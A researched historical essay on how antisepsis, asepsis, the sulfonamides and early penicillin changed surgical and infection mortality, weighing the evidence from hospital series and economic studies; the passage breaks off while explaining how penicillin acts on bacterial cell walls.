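# Antibiotics, safer surgery and the governance of new technology: the record from the 1930s to 2026

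## Infection and surgery before antibacterial drugs

Antibacterial drugs kill bacteria or stop their growth inside the body. Doctors had almost none for ordinary wound infections until 1935, when the sulfonamides (sulfa drugs), a family of synthetic chemicals, came into use. Penicillin followed in the 1940s. It is an antibiotic, a word that originally meant an antibacterial substance made by a microbe and later came to include synthetic relatives. Doctors can give antibacterial drugs to treat an existing infection or beforehand to prevent one (prophylaxis).

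Between 1935 and 1960, antibacterial drugs made many deadly infections curable, and surgeons began to attempt much more than before. Many accounts credit antibiotics with making major surgery safe. Whether that is right depends on how safe surgery was before these drugs, which varied enormously from one operation to another.

### How a wound becomes infected

Skin and the linings of the gut and airways keep bacteria out of the tissues beneath. A cut opens that barrier to bacteria on whatever touches the wound, such as road dirt, clothing, the surgeon's hands, instruments or dressings. The German surgeon Curt Schimmelbusch wrote, "Practically, all infection is by contact," in a manual quoted in *The Book World of Medicine and Science* (1895). Clotted blood and crushed tissue feed the bacteria, and the body's defences reach this material poorly because they travel in the bloodstream. Bacteria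 already live in the bowel, and when an appendix bursts or a surgeon cuts into the gut, they spill out and inflame the abdominal lining, a condition called peritonitis.

Infection becomes life-threatening when it spreads. *The Treatment of Fractures from a Common-Sense Point of View* (1907), an article in a London medical weekly, describes how this happened in an open fracture, where a wound in the skin reaches the broken bone. Bacteria attacked the soft tissues first and then the ends of the bone. The patient could die of the bone infection or of pyaemia, in which bacteria travel in the blood and cause abscesses elsewhere. Doctors today use the word "sepsis" for a life-threatening reaction of the body to infection. Nineteenth-century surgeons used it for any wound infection, so a "septic death" in an old hospital report does not correspond to the modern diagnosis.

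Surgeons classify operations by their risk of infection. A clean operation does not enter the gut, the airways or any other organ that carries bacteria, so any bacteria in the wound must come from outside. In a contaminated operation, bacteria reach the wound whatever the surgeon does, because the bowel is open or an accident has driven dirt into the tissues.

### Anaesthesia

On 16 October 1846 surgeons in Boston first operated under anaesthesia. Brown (2022) explains in *The 'New World of Surgery'* that anaesthesia lessened shock and removed the need for haste, which opened the way to longer and more invasive procedures such as ovariotomy, the removal of a diseased ovary. It did not, however, prevent bacterial infection. The death rate from amputations at Massachusetts General Hospital rose from 19% to 23% after anaesthesia arrived there, according to *From Barbers and Butchers to Modern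 Surgeons* (Distillations, 2018), a review of Lindsey Fitzharris's biography of Joseph Lister. The rise is small, and the patients who now agreed to an operation may have differed from those who had agreed before, so it hardly proves that surgery had become more dangerous. But more people were having operations at about the same risk as before, so more of them died of infection.

By the 1860s many British surgeons were alarmed by deaths from pyaemia and from erysipelas, a spreading skin infection, after operations in large city hospitals. The Edinburgh obstetrician James Young Simpson called the problem "hospitalism". Brown notes that historians still disagree about whether death rates had risen or whether Simpson had created the controversy.

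### Lister's eleven fractures

Every surgeon knew that a broken leg did not endanger life or limb if the skin was intact, but often killed the patient if there was a wound over the break. To explain this difference, Lister, then a surgeon at the Glasgow Royal Infirmary, argued in articles from 1867, reprinted in *The Collected Papers of Joseph, Baron Lister* (1909), that the wound let air reach the spilled blood, which then putrefied and poisoned the patient. Louis Pasteur had shown that living germs in the air, not its gases, cause putrefaction. Lister saw support for this in chest injuries. When a broken rib punctured the lung, air poured into the chest cavity but no pus formed, which he attributed to the airways filtering out the germs. When a chest wound from outside stayed open, dangerous suppuration always followed. He therefore reasoned that a dressing that killed germs should make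 an open fracture behave like a closed one. He chose carbolic acid, having read in 1864 of its effect on the sewage of Carlisle.

Joseph Lister used antisepsis, the killing of microbes in or around a wound with chemicals. He correctly believed that germs caused wound infections, but he thought they came mainly from the air. Later work showed that contact was the main route, though his carbolic acid dressing worked against germs from either source. His first successful case was an eleven-year-old boy whose leg was broken by a cart wheel in August 1865. The house surgeon laid lint dipped in carbolic acid on the wound and left it for four days. No pus had formed, and the bone was firm after six weeks.

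Lister's series had eleven cases. One patient, a quarryman whose thigh bone had been broken by falling rock, died after an irregular projection from the lower part of the bone wore through the main artery behind his knee. This happened more than three months after the injury, when the bone had already knit together. Another patient lost his leg to hospital gangrene, a destructive wound infection found in crowded wards. These results were remarkable for an injury that, according to the 1907 account, could kill as many as 60% of its victims in those decades.

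Lister's series of eleven cases was also selective. Four of the eleven were patients of his colleagues. He mentioned but did not number a failed first attempt in March 1865 and two mild cases that went well, and he corrected the proofs only about nineteen days after the last patient's accident. Later writers have made the results look both worse and better than Lister reported. Tröhler (2014), in *Statistics and the British Controversy about the Effects of Joseph Lister's System*, counts two deaths where Lister describes one. Fitzharris, quoted in Distillations, says there was no gangrene on Lister's wards after he introduced his system, but Lister himself described hospital gangrene in two of the eleven cases.

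### How far to trust the hospital figures

In 1870 Lister published his first statistical comparison. Before antisepsis, 16 of his 35 amputation patients had died (46%); afterwards, 6 of 40 died (15%). The comparison did not convince his critics, some of whom were still asking him for adequate figures in 1890. Tröhler compares Lister's figures for arm amputations with rates for the whole infirmary, which the historian David Hamilton calculated from its annual reports.

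| Year | Whole infirmary, deaths after arm amputation | Lister's wards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1864 | 25% | 4 of 7 |
| 1865 | 9% | no figures |
| 1866 | 35% | 3 of 5 |
| 1867 | 60% | 0 of 3 |
| 1868 | 59% | 0 of 3 |
| 1869 | 34% | 1 of 6 |

Lister's death rate fell from 7 in 12 operations to 1 in 12. But he left out 1865, a good year for the infirmary, saying its records were imperfect, and Tröhler suspects this was a pretext. The infirmary's death rate also swung widely with no change of method, from between nothing and 30% around 1845 to as high as 65–75% in the mid-1850s, so a surgeon who started counting in a bad year would see an improvement whatever he did. Nutrition and wages in Glasgow were also improving, which may have helped patients resist infection.

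Still, Lister's wards improved while the rest of the hospital got worse, which bad luck in the starting year does not easily explain. Chance alone is also unlikely to explain the full amputation series. The main weakness is that nobody can now check whether the patients treated before and after the introduction of antisepsis were alike. *The Lancet* repeatedly proposed that a teaching hospital use antisepsis in one ward and compare it with the others, but no hospital seems to have done so.

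Worboys (2013), in *Joseph Lister and the performance of antiseptic surgery*, argues that Lister's critics had good reasons for their doubts, given what surgeons knew at the time. One critic, Lawson Tait of Birmingham, relied on strict cleanliness and reported 3 deaths in 100 ovariotomies done without Lister's methods. An American editorial supporting Lister, *The Present Position of Antiseptic Surgery* (1891), wrongly gives his death rate for amputations as his rate for "all operations".

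Results from Helsinki and Halle are stronger evidence for antisepsis. Mynter (1879), in *The Influence on Mortality of the Antiseptic Treatment in Wounds on the Head*, translated the results of a Helsinki professor who treated head wounds by the old methods until 1869 and by Lister's from 1870. Deaths from wounds that laid the skull bare fell from 7 in 37 cases to 1 in 67, while deaths from simple wounds hardly changed, from 3 in 82 to 3 in 95. Better food or a healthier hospital might be expected to help both groups, although the simple wounds had little room to improve. At Richard von Volkmann's clinic in Halle, 12 of 14 patients with open fractures died before antisepsis and none of 75 died after it, according to *The Progress of Surgery in the Last Twenty-Five Years* (1895), an address to Oxfordshire doctors. These are also before-and-after comparisons, but a change that large is hard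 to explain by the choice of patients.

The clearest evidence of the limits of antisepsis also came from Halle. Volkmann and Kraske's report on the clinic, summarised in *Surgery* (1879), lists 139 uncomplicated amputations with 4 deaths. In another 15 amputations, the patient already had septicaemia (infection in the blood) or pyaemia on arrival, and 8 of those patients died. Carbolic acid on a wound could stop bacteria from getting in, but it could not kill bacteria already in the bloodstream, and surgeons had no drug that could.

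### From antisepsis to asepsis

Asepsis means keeping microbes out of the wound. The bacteriologist Robert Koch gave surgeons a reason to prefer it in 1881, when he found that carbolic acid killed germs much less effectively than they had assumed and that hot steam killed them very well. Through the 1880s surgeons in the German-speaking countries brought laboratory methods into the operating room, boiling instruments, steaming dressings and scrubbing their hands by a fixed routine. In 1892 Schimmelbusch, who worked at Ernst von Bergmann's clinic in Berlin, described the whole procedure in a guide that surgeons across Europe read in translation. A British review of the guide, *The Aseptic Treatment of Wounds* (1895), defines the method as asepsis "by a process of sterilisation rather than by the action of antiseptics". *Listerism, its Decline and its Persistence* (Pennington, 1995) traces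 the introduction of the new techniques at three British teaching hospitals between 1890 and 1899.

In practice the two methods overlapped. Surgeons who boiled their instruments still disinfected skin and hands with chemicals, and the 1907 article on fractures still recommended a carbolic scrub around the wound. By then, deaths from pyaemia, a blood-borne wound infection, had become uncommon in good hospitals. The Oxfordshire address records that surgeons at St Thomas's in London performed 1,108 operations in 1892, and that 11 patients died of pyaemia, some of whom had caught it before admission.

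Asepsis protects only wounds that start out clean. Worboys (2018), in *The History of Surgical Wound Infection*, counts the contaminated wounds of the First World War among the main infection challenges surgeons faced in the twentieth century.

### What was safe by 1930, and what was not

Hernia repair shows both sides of that limit. In an inguinal hernia, a loop of bowel pushes through a weak place in the groin. In a planned repair, the surgeon returns the bowel unopened and sews up the gap, so the operation is clean. *Radical Cure for Inguinal Hernia*, an article from the antiseptic era, lists results from six surgeons that total 5 deaths in 1,017 operations, or 0.5%. Edoardo Bassini, whose technique became the standard, had lost 1 patient in 262. *Some Remarks on the Operation for Hernia* (Bennett, Texas, 1905) also put the death rate below 1%. These were skilled surgeons reporting their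 own work, probably on fairly healthy patients, and average hospitals may have done worse. Even so, planned hernia repair had come close to its present safety some thirty years before the first sulfonamide. *Laparoscopic vs. Open-Groin Hernia Repair in Romania* (2025) gives a national death rate of 0.34% over five years, in a population that included many old people with heart and kidney disease. Planned repair had not been very deadly earlier either, since *Radical Cure* also lists a surgeon of the pre-antiseptic period with 7 deaths in 339 operations.

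A hernia is strangulated when trapped bowel loses its blood supply, and the patient then needs an emergency operation on bowel that may be dying. *Hernia* (1895) reports that 43% of 940 such patients died at three large London hospitals in the years up to 1884. Reported death rates varied widely by source. *Mortality of Surgical Operations in the Upper Lake States*, an American compilation, lists 133 deaths in 220 operations in an old Paris series and a death rate of 1 in 12 in one surgeon's own record.

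The death rate did fall. A Zurich doctor collected 1,491 cases from about 1880 onwards, of which 16.5% were fatal. *Progress in Surgery* (1897), which reports his figures, gives antiseptics only part of the credit and suggests that earlier operation may have mattered more, because only 8% of patients whom surgeons reached within 24 hours died. When the bowel looked gangrenous and the surgeon cut a piece out, more than 60% died, though that figure is based on 12 cases. Patients also died of causes other than infection. John Croft, a London surgeon, reviewed the 13 deaths among his own 44 antiseptic operations and found none from peritonitis. Nine of the patients had died of exhaustion, after long suffering and in old age, and an antibacterial drug would have done little for them.

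A perforated appendix was often fatal in the years just before the new drugs arrived. In February 1935, Wright, Aaron and colleagues analysed 44 patients at two hospitals in Buffalo, New York, whose appendix had burst and spread infection through the abdomen (*The Management of Patients with Diffuse Peritonitis*, 1939). Nearly all had had an operation, and 20 of the 44 (45%) had died. The doctors considered the two hospitals typical of the country. In an earlier series that included all acute appendicitis, burst or not, 26 of 144 patients died after surgery during an acute attack at the German Hospital in Philadelphia in 1900.

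For comparison, *Appendectomy: a contemporary appraisal* records that surgeons at American military hospitals removed 4,950 appendixes in the year to January 1993. Of these, 1,032 were perforated, and four patients died overall. Even if all four had perforated appendixes, the death rate for such cases was below 0.4%. The two groups are not equivalent, because the military patients were mostly young and a perforated appendix does not always cause peritonitis throughout the abdomen. But differences between the patients could not plausibly explain all of the hundredfold fall, and asepsis cannot explain much of it, because Buffalo's surgeons already used it in 1935.

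Open fractures and chest operations were also dangerous. Antisepsis had made open fractures far less deadly than in Lister's youth, but scrubbing could not reach dirt driven deep into muscle and bone. Surgeons operating on the chest had to open a cavity that Lister had seen form pus whenever an outside wound stayed open. To operate on the lung, they also had to cut into airways, which carry bacteria.

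By about 1930, one large class of operations had become fairly safe without any antibacterial drug, but another still killed a large share of patients, often through infection present before the surgeon began. Deaths from infectious disease were already falling, and blood transfusion and better anaesthesia were about to make surgery safer in ways unrelated to bacteria. The question for the later record is how much of the safety surgery gained after 1935 came from the new drugs, and how much from asepsis, earlier operation and these other advances. If the drugs were responsible, the gains should be largest where bacteria were already in the tissues, and small in operations like Bassini's, where there were few deaths left to prevent.

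## The sulfonamides, 1935 to 1943

### Prontosil

In 1927 the German dye and drug company Bayer put the physician Gerhard Domagk in charge of a new bacteriology laboratory. Domagk was following an idea of Paul Ehrlich, an earlier German researcher. Dyes stick to bacteria on a microscope slide, so Ehrlich had reasoned that some dye might also stick to bacteria inside the body and kill them without harming the patient. According to Irvine Loudon's *The Use of Historical Controls and Concurrent Controls to Assess the Effects of Sulphonamides* (James Lind Library, 2002), Domagk tested each new Bayer dye in a dish on streptococci, bacteria that cause many severe infections, and then tried the dyes that seemed to work on mice.

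In December 1932 the chemists Josef Klarer and Fritz Mietzsch gave Domagk a red dye containing a sulfonamide group, a cluster of atoms that helped the colour last in fabric. The dye had no effect on bacteria in a dish, but Domagk tried it on mice anyway, for reasons he never explained. He injected 26 mice with virulent streptococci and gave 12 of them the dye by stomach tube an hour and a half later. All 12 survived, and the other 14 died within four days. Bayer applied for a patent that month, according to *The Silent Pandemic*, a history of drug resistance, but Domagk published nothing until February 1935. Loudon suspects that the patent caused the delay.

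Bayer called the dye Prontosil. Later in 1935 chemists at the Pasteur Institute in Paris worked out why it had failed in the dish. The body splits Prontosil in two, and only the colourless part, sulfanilamide, acts on bacteria. An Austrian chemist had described sulfanilamide in his doctoral thesis in 1908, so Bayer could not patent it. It was also cheaper to make than Prontosil, and many companies were soon selling it.

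Sulfanilamide stops bacteria from making folate, a vitamin they need to grow. Bacteria build folate from smaller molecules, including para-aminobenzoic acid (PABA), and sulfanilamide resembles PABA closely enough to occupy the enzyme that normally processes it. Because the drug and PABA compete for the same enzyme, enough PABA cancels the drug's effect. Humans get folate from food, so the drug does not deprive their cells of it. *Navigating Antibacterial Frontiers*, a review of antibacterial drugs, adds that sulfonamides stop bacteria from multiplying but do not kill them. The patient's own defences must kill them.

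### Childbed fever in London

Childbed fever is an infection of the genital tract after birth. Streptococci caused almost all the fatal cases, usually by spreading to the abdominal lining or the blood, where no antiseptic could reach them. Leonard Colebrook, who ran the research laboratory at Queen Charlotte's, a London maternity hospital, had already tried vaccines and arsenic compounds without success. In 1935 he found a reference to Domagk's work and, with some difficulty, persuaded Bayer to send him Prontosil. He and Meave Kenny, the hospital's resident medical officer, gave it first to only the sickest women and later to every patient with streptococcal childbed fever. Loudon gives the results, and those of a later series treated with sulfanilamide.

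| Patients at Queen Charlotte's | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier comparison group, no Prontosil | 38 | 9 | 24% |
| Last group before Prontosil | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| First Prontosil series (June 1936) | 38 | 3 | 8% |
| Second Prontosil series (December 1936) | 26 | 0 | 0% |
| Sulfanilamide series (1937) | 100 | 8 | 8% |

The first series was small, and even if Prontosil had done nothing, chance would produce a gap as large as 3 deaths against 10 about one time in fifteen. Together, the two Prontosil series had 3 deaths in 64 patients, compared with 19 in the 76 patients before them, and chance is a poor explanation for that difference. The hospital's death rate had stayed between 18% and 29% from 1931 to 1934, so Colebrook had not started counting in an unusually bad year.

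Colebrook worried more that the streptococcus itself might have become less dangerous. He asked other hospitals, and some had seen milder infections. Frank Gibberd, an obstetric surgeon who reviewed the results in 1937, cited a London hospital where deaths had been falling without any sulfonamide, though slowly and only slightly. The speed with which very sick women recovered seems to have convinced Colebrook. Two patients in the second series had both peritonitis and severe blood infection, a combination that he said had "almost invariably proved fatal", and both got well quickly. Three women in the first series who seemed to have spreading peritonitis recovered without abdominal surgery, according to *Childbed Fever*, a 1936 newspaper report on the trial.

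Colebrook had also tightened asepsis at the hospital after he arrived in 1930. That would mainly have reduced the number of women who caught the infection, but his figures cover only women who already had it.

He never compared his patients with untreated patients over the same period, and Loudon thinks he was right not to, since it would have meant watching women die. For milder diseases doctors did need such trials, and the results were less uniform. Two controlled trials of sulfanilamide found no benefit in scarlet fever, which is caused by the same species of streptococcus. Loudon remarks that if researchers had tested the drugs only on scarlet fever, they might have dismissed them.

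In England and Wales, the death rate from childbed fever had stayed about the same since the middle of the nineteenth century. It was 19.5 per 10,000 births in 1934, fell to 5.4 by 1940, and was below 3 by 1944, when penicillin was only just becoming available.

### Measuring the effect across the United States

No one kept state-by-state records of sulfonamide use in the United States, so researchers cannot compare states that used more of the drugs with states that used less. Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith (2009), in *Modern Medicine and the 20th Century Decline in Mortality*, relied on timing instead. Large-scale American production began in 1937, just after newspapers reported that Prontosil had cured one of President Roosevelt's sons. A full course cost roughly $35 to $100 in 2009 money, and by 1941 doctors were treating 10 to 15 million people a year with the drugs. If the drugs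 saved many lives, deaths from the infections they treated should have started falling faster in about 1937, while deaths from other infections should not have.

The three economists studied deaths in childbirth, from pneumonia and from scarlet fever. Official statistics merged pneumonia with influenza, which sulfonamides do not treat, so they had to use the combined figure. They dropped meningitis because its death rate fluctuated sharply with outbreaks. For comparison they chose tuberculosis, a major infectious disease that no sulfonamide could treat.

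They first searched the years 1933 to 1942 for the year when the trend in each death rate changed most clearly. For childbirth and scarlet fever it was 1937. For pneumonia it was 1938, when sulfapyridine, a sulfonamide that worked better against pneumonia, became available. The trend in tuberculosis deaths showed no significant change.

They then estimated the size of the effect by difference-in-differences. Many death rates were falling anyway, so a plain before-and-after comparison would credit the drugs with whatever better food or housing had done. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected group over the same period. With state death rates for 1925 to 1943, the simpler of their two models has this form:

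log(death rate) = b × (treated × after) + c × (treated × year) + d × treated + e × year + state terms + error

"Treated" is 1 for the disease that sulfonamides could treat and 0 for tuberculosis, and "after" is 1 from 1937. The term with c lets the two diseases follow different long-run trends. The state terms absorb any shift that both diseases shared in a given state after 1937, so b measures the extra fall in the treated disease. Because the model uses logarithms, b = −0.3 would mean about 26% fewer deaths. The other model also lets the downward slope steepen after 1937, which makes sense because the drugs took some years to reach everyone. It generally gives larger effects.

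All of this depends on the assumption that, apart from the sulfonamides, nothing after 1937 changed the mortality trends for the treated diseases differently from the trend for tuberculosis. If obstetric care improved suddenly in 1938, for instance, the method would wrongly attribute the lives saved by better care to the drugs.

*Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality* (2010) estimates that between 1937 and 1943 sulfonamides reduced maternal deaths by 24–36%, pneumonia deaths by 17–32% and scarlet fever deaths by 52–65%. By its estimates, they also reduced total mortality by 2–3% and raised life expectancy by 0.4 to 0.7 years.

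The maternal estimate fits the hospital evidence fairly well. Childbed fever caused about 40% of maternal deaths in the mid-1930s, and the death rate among Colebrook's patients had dropped by about four-fifths. If every American patient had done as well, maternal deaths would have fallen by about 32%. The upper estimate of 36% is therefore a little too high for childbed fever alone, unless the disease caused more maternal deaths than the records show. The pneumonia estimate is less reliable. In the 2009 version, it shrank by roughly half when Jayachandran and colleagues left out 1935 to 1937, when deaths rose briefly for unexplained reasons.

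The effect on scarlet fever is the hardest to accept at face value, because it is the largest and yet the two controlled trials found none. Those trials may have been unable to detect a difference in deaths because the disease had become mild, and the drugs may have saved children who developed complications such as pneumonia. Or something else may have sped up the decline. Whichever explanation is right, the total hardly changes, because scarlet fever caused only about 0.2% of American deaths before 1937.

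American life expectancy rose by about 4.8 years between 1936 and 1943, and sulfonamides account for roughly a tenth of that gain. This is a large share for one family of drugs in seven years, and probably an underestimate, because the calculation leaves out meningitis and several other infections that sulfonamides treated. Even so, most of the gain had other causes.

### Who gained less

The same economists found that the drugs reduced death rates less among Black Americans than among white Americans. Most Black Americans lived in the South, often far from a doctor, and segregated hospitals gave them worse care. Many Black mothers in the South gave birth at home with untrained midwives, who were unlikely to have sulfonamides. The drugs were cheap, so price alone does not explain the gap.

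*The Long Run Economic Effects of Medical Innovation* (Bhalotra, Clarke and Venkataramani, 2026) uses the censuses of 1980 to 2000 to follow the survivors into middle age. Pneumonia deaths fell furthest after 1937 in the states where pneumonia had been worst, so babies born there gained the most from being born after the drugs arrived. On average, those babies went on to have more schooling, higher incomes and more employment, and fewer had disabilities that limited their work. The effects were larger in states with more pharmacists per head, as one would expect if the drugs were the cause. This is also a difference-in-differences design, but it needs a stronger assumption than the mortality study. It assumes that states with a lot of pneumonia would have developed like states with little if they had had less of it.

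Black children were two to three times as likely as white children to get pneumonia. Bhalotra and colleagues find that infant health improved more among Black Americans in absolute terms. This is compatible with the smaller percentage fall in deaths in the earlier study, because a smaller percentage of a much higher rate can still be more lives. How much those children benefited later in life depended heavily on where they were born. Early access to sulfonamides raised Black men's incomes by 9.3% in the tenth of states with the fewest Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation and discrimination, and by 3.1% in the tenth with the most. Black women's incomes rose by 1.7% in the first group of states and fell by 2.1% in the second. White Americans showed no such pattern. Differences in how far pneumonia deaths fell explain only 5–15% of the gap between states, which suggests that most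 of it arose later, in schools and jobs.

On average, Black men gained less schooling from early antibiotics than white men did, but more income and employment. The University of Warwick's summary, *Early antibiotics delivered lifelong economic gains* (2026), describes Black Americans as getting smaller returns in education and income, which is right about Black men's schooling but wrong about their income.

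### Elixir Sulfanilamide

American companies sold sulfanilamide mostly as tablets, capsules and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a kidney poison used in antifreeze (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The product was 72% diethylene glycol, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Massengill's laboratory checked its flavour, appearance and smell, and in September the company began shipping 240 gallons of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" around the country (Ballentine, 1981).

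Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 105 people and put more than 300 in hospital, according to the AIHP's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*. Many of the dead were children with sore throats. A few animal tests would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol, the solvent in the elixir, damages the kidneys. But the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not require companies to test new medicines for safety or ban the sale of poisonous ones.

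The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the name "Elixir" implied that it contained alcohol. It contained none, so Massengill was guilty of misbranding. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no case. Almost all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, tracing patients from sales slips and incomplete prescription records. They and local officials recovered all but the roughly six gallons that patients had drunk.

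Congress was already considering a replacement for the 1906 law. Aronson notes in *When I use a word . . . Medicines regulation* that a bill had been in preparation for several years against opposition from drug companies. The FDA had surveyed sulfanilamide manufacturers that summer and drafted a plan for regulating the drug, but had not yet acted on it. The deaths led Congress to pass the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Under the Act, patients also needed a prescription for sulfonamides. Sulfapyridine was the first important new drug to go through the process. Congress did not require proof that a drug worked until 1962.

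The safety rule closed the gap that had let Massengill sell its elixir. Aronson writes, however, that medicines containing diethylene glycol have continued to poison people, even though many other countries have since set up similar regulators.

### Sulfa powder in wounds

Colebrook's patients had taken Prontosil by mouth or injection, and it had reached the bacteria through the blood. Military surgeons also wanted to put sulfonamides directly into wounds. In *The Casualty Surgery of Air Raids*, the wartime British surgeon FitzGibbon describes spraying sulfanilamide powder over raw tissue and credits it with a large reduction in sepsis. He believed the powder dissolved well enough to reach every crevice.

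The US Army was just as enthusiastic, partly because it misunderstood why wounds had healed so well at Pearl Harbor. Dalton and Lyons, in the AMEDD Center of History and Heritage's *The AMEDD Historian* (2018), quote Robert Hardaway, an Army surgeon who was there. About a week before the attack, a visiting New York surgeon had lectured in Honolulu on how wounds were treated in the First World War. Hardaway and his colleagues followed those methods. They cut away dead tissue, washed the wound, left it open and closed it after three days. They also sprinkled in a little sulfanilamide from salt shakers. The wounds healed without infection, and a team of distinguished surgeons sent to inspect the results credited the powder. The Surgeon General then recommended a packet of it for every soldier's first-aid kit.

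In North Africa from 1942, medical staff poured sulfonamide powder into wounds in lumps and often did not cut away the dead tissue. The wounds became infected. Edward Churchill, the Army's chief surgical consultant there from March 1943, saw sulfonamides replacing early surgery and pressed for a return to the older methods. The Army had removed the sulfonamide packets by 1944. Hardaway gave his account more than fifty years later and had reason to favour the surgeon's part in it, but Churchill's observations at the time support him.

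At Pearl Harbor and in North Africa, the amount of surgery changed along with the use of sulfonamide powder, so neither was a fair test of the drug. Surgeons at the US Army's 12th General Hospital planned a better test, in which they would put sulfonamide into every other wound that seemed unsafe to close and treat the rest mainly by cleaning, cutting away damaged tissue and packing with gauze. Alternating the treatments would stop surgeons from choosing the more promising wounds for the drug.

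The way sulfonamides work gives good reason to expect little from the powder. Pus and dying tissue contain PABA and other substances that help bacteria grow without making their own folate. The body's defences, which have to kill the bacteria, also reach such tissue poorly. The powder itself often failed to reach the worst parts of a wound. *Class 9 Items*, a guide to the Army's medical supplies, reports that the chief surgeon of the First US Army advised against it in July 1944 because it made wounds dirtier, left their deepest parts untreated, and gave an excessive dose to soldiers who were also taking sulfa pills. Surgeons still had to remove dead tissue by hand, as they had before 1935.

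### Early resistance in gonorrhoea

In the mid-1930s, sulfonamides became the first antibacterial drugs that doctors used against gonorrhoea. Within a decade they were failing in many patients because the bacteria had become resistant. *Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, a 2026 review named after the bacterium, reports that many samples from patients were resistant by 1944.

*Genomic evolution of Neisseria gonorrhoeae since the preantibiotic era (1928–2013)* found that nearly 10% of stored Danish samples from the 1940s were highly resistant to sulfonamides. No sample from before 1950 was resistant to penicillin. The share resistant to sulfonamides may have been different in other countries, or among the patients whom doctors noticed because treatment had failed, but the laboratory results confirm what doctors were seeing in their clinics.

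By 1943, doctors in Britain were giving penicillin to patients with sulfonamide-resistant gonorrhoea, according to *Epidemiological Trends of Antibiotic Resistant Gonorrhoea in the United Kingdom*. The medical profession had therefore seen bacteria become resistant to the sulfonamides before most doctors had prescribed penicillin. In *The war against bacteria*, Davenport writes that penicillin overtook the sulfonamides partly because it worked against resistant infections, had milder side effects and could treat syphilis.

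## How penicillin was found, tested and mass-produced, 1928 to 1945

In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed a kind of mould that produced penicillin, but for most of the next fifteen years hardly anyone tried to make a medicine from it. Oxford scientists purified the drug in 1940. In 1943 British doctors were giving it for resistant gonorrhoea, and by 1945 American companies were making several tons a year.

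### Fleming's mould

In the summer of 1928 Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, went on holiday and left several culture plates of staphylococci on his bench. These bacteria cause boils and many wound infections. A mould spore, probably from a laboratory downstairs, landed on one of the plates. According to *Alexander Fleming*, a biographical article, a cool spell followed by a heat wave let the mould mature while the bacteria were still dividing, which is the only time penicillin can destroy them. When Fleming returned, he found a clear zone around the mould where the bacteria had dissolved.

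In his 1929 paper, excerpted in Mailer and Mason's *Penicillin*, Fleming reported that broth in which the mould had grown for a week or two stopped or killed many common disease bacteria and was harmless to animals. But the only use named in the paper's title is "the isolation of B. influenzae", a bacterium that lives in the nose and throat and tolerates penicillin. Fleming was partly offering his colleagues a laboratory reagent, which they could add to a culture to suppress other bacteria and isolate this one.

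Penicillin was unstable, and Fleming could not purify it. The biochemist Harold Raistrick tried to produce larger quantities between 1929 and 1932 but also gave up. Henry (2019), in *Etymologia*, records that Cecil Paine, a Sheffield pathologist, used penicillin to cure newborn babies of gonorrhoeal eye infections in 1930. Doctors could reach an infected eye from outside, but to treat an infection deep in the body they needed a drug pure enough to inject.

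Mailer and Mason also blame the sulfonamides, which drew attention away from other antibacterial substances after 1935. But *The Discovery of Penicillin* reports that interest had already waned by the early 1930s, so the sulfonamides cannot explain the earlier years. They may even have helped, because they proved that a drug could cure an infection through the bloodstream. The mould was not hard to get either. Fleming sent it to anyone who asked, including Charles Thom, the US Department of Agriculture's leading expert on moulds, and a Dr Schmidt in Germany.

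### Purification and the mouse experiment

In 1938 Howard Florey, professor of pathology at Oxford, and the biochemist Ernst Chain, a refugee from Nazi Germany, began to study natural antibacterial substances. Chain reviewed the published reports and thought penicillin was the most promising. Their colleague Norman Heatley devised a way to measure a sample's strength by its effect on bacteria, so researchers could compare samples in "units" of antibacterial activity long before anyone had the pure drug to weigh. One unit corresponds to about 0.6 millionths of a gram of pure penicillin.

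Heatley also helped work out how to extract penicillin from the broth. Penicillin is an acid. In cold, acidified broth it dissolves more readily in a solvent such as ether than in water, so it passes into the solvent and leaves many impurities behind. Heatley proposed moving it back into water by changing the acidity again, which is done by shaking the solvent with slightly alkaline water. The penicillin is then stable enough to freeze-dry into a powder.

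By 25 May 1940 the group had enough powder for a decisive test, described in *The birth of the antibiotic era* (Ellis, 2016). They injected eight mice with a lethal dose of streptococci and gave four of them penicillin under the skin. Only the four treated mice survived. Two days later they infected ten more. All six treated mice survived, and three of the four untreated mice died. If penicillin had done nothing, chance would produce results this favourable about once in 2,000 attempts. *Discovery of Penicillin* (Horgan) points out that penicillin is deadly to guinea pigs because it upsets their gut bacteria, so the group was lucky to have used mice instead.

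### The first patients

Treating people took far more penicillin than treating mice, because a man weighs about 3,000 times as much as a mouse. The first patient in the Oxford trial was Albert Alexander, a 43-year-old policeman. Staphylococci and streptococci had spread through his blood, causing abscesses in his lungs and an infection in the bone of his upper arm, and sulfonamides had failed. Florey's team began treatment on 12 February 1941, according to The Spokesman-Review. Alexander improved within a day and was much better after five. The team extracted penicillin from his urine and injected it again, but the supply still ran out, and he died a month later. He had received 220,000 units in all, about an eighth of a gram of pure drug.

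Ellis describes four more patients from the group's report in *The Lancet* that August. A 15-year-old boy had a streptococcal hip infection that sulfonamides could not cure, and a man had a large carbuncle. Both recovered rapidly. A 14-year-old with a staphylococcal infection of the thigh bone and hip, whose case had seemed hopeless, was well after two weeks. The fourth was a boy dying of an infected blood clot behind the eye. He made a remarkable recovery, but a week later an artery in his brain, weakened by the infection, burst and killed him.

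Two of these five patients died, and the trial had no untreated group. The results were still persuasive, because staphylococcal infections of the blood were usually fatal and these patients improved so quickly. Penicillin also worked in the presence of pus, which had made the sulfonamides ineffective.

### How penicillin kills bacteria

The fluid inside a bacterium is more concentrated than its surroundings, so water constantly pushes in. A rigid wall keeps the cell from bursting. The wall is a mesh of long sugar chains, tied together by short chains of amino acids. As the bacterium grows, it has to cut openings in the mesh, insert new material and tie the new strands in place.

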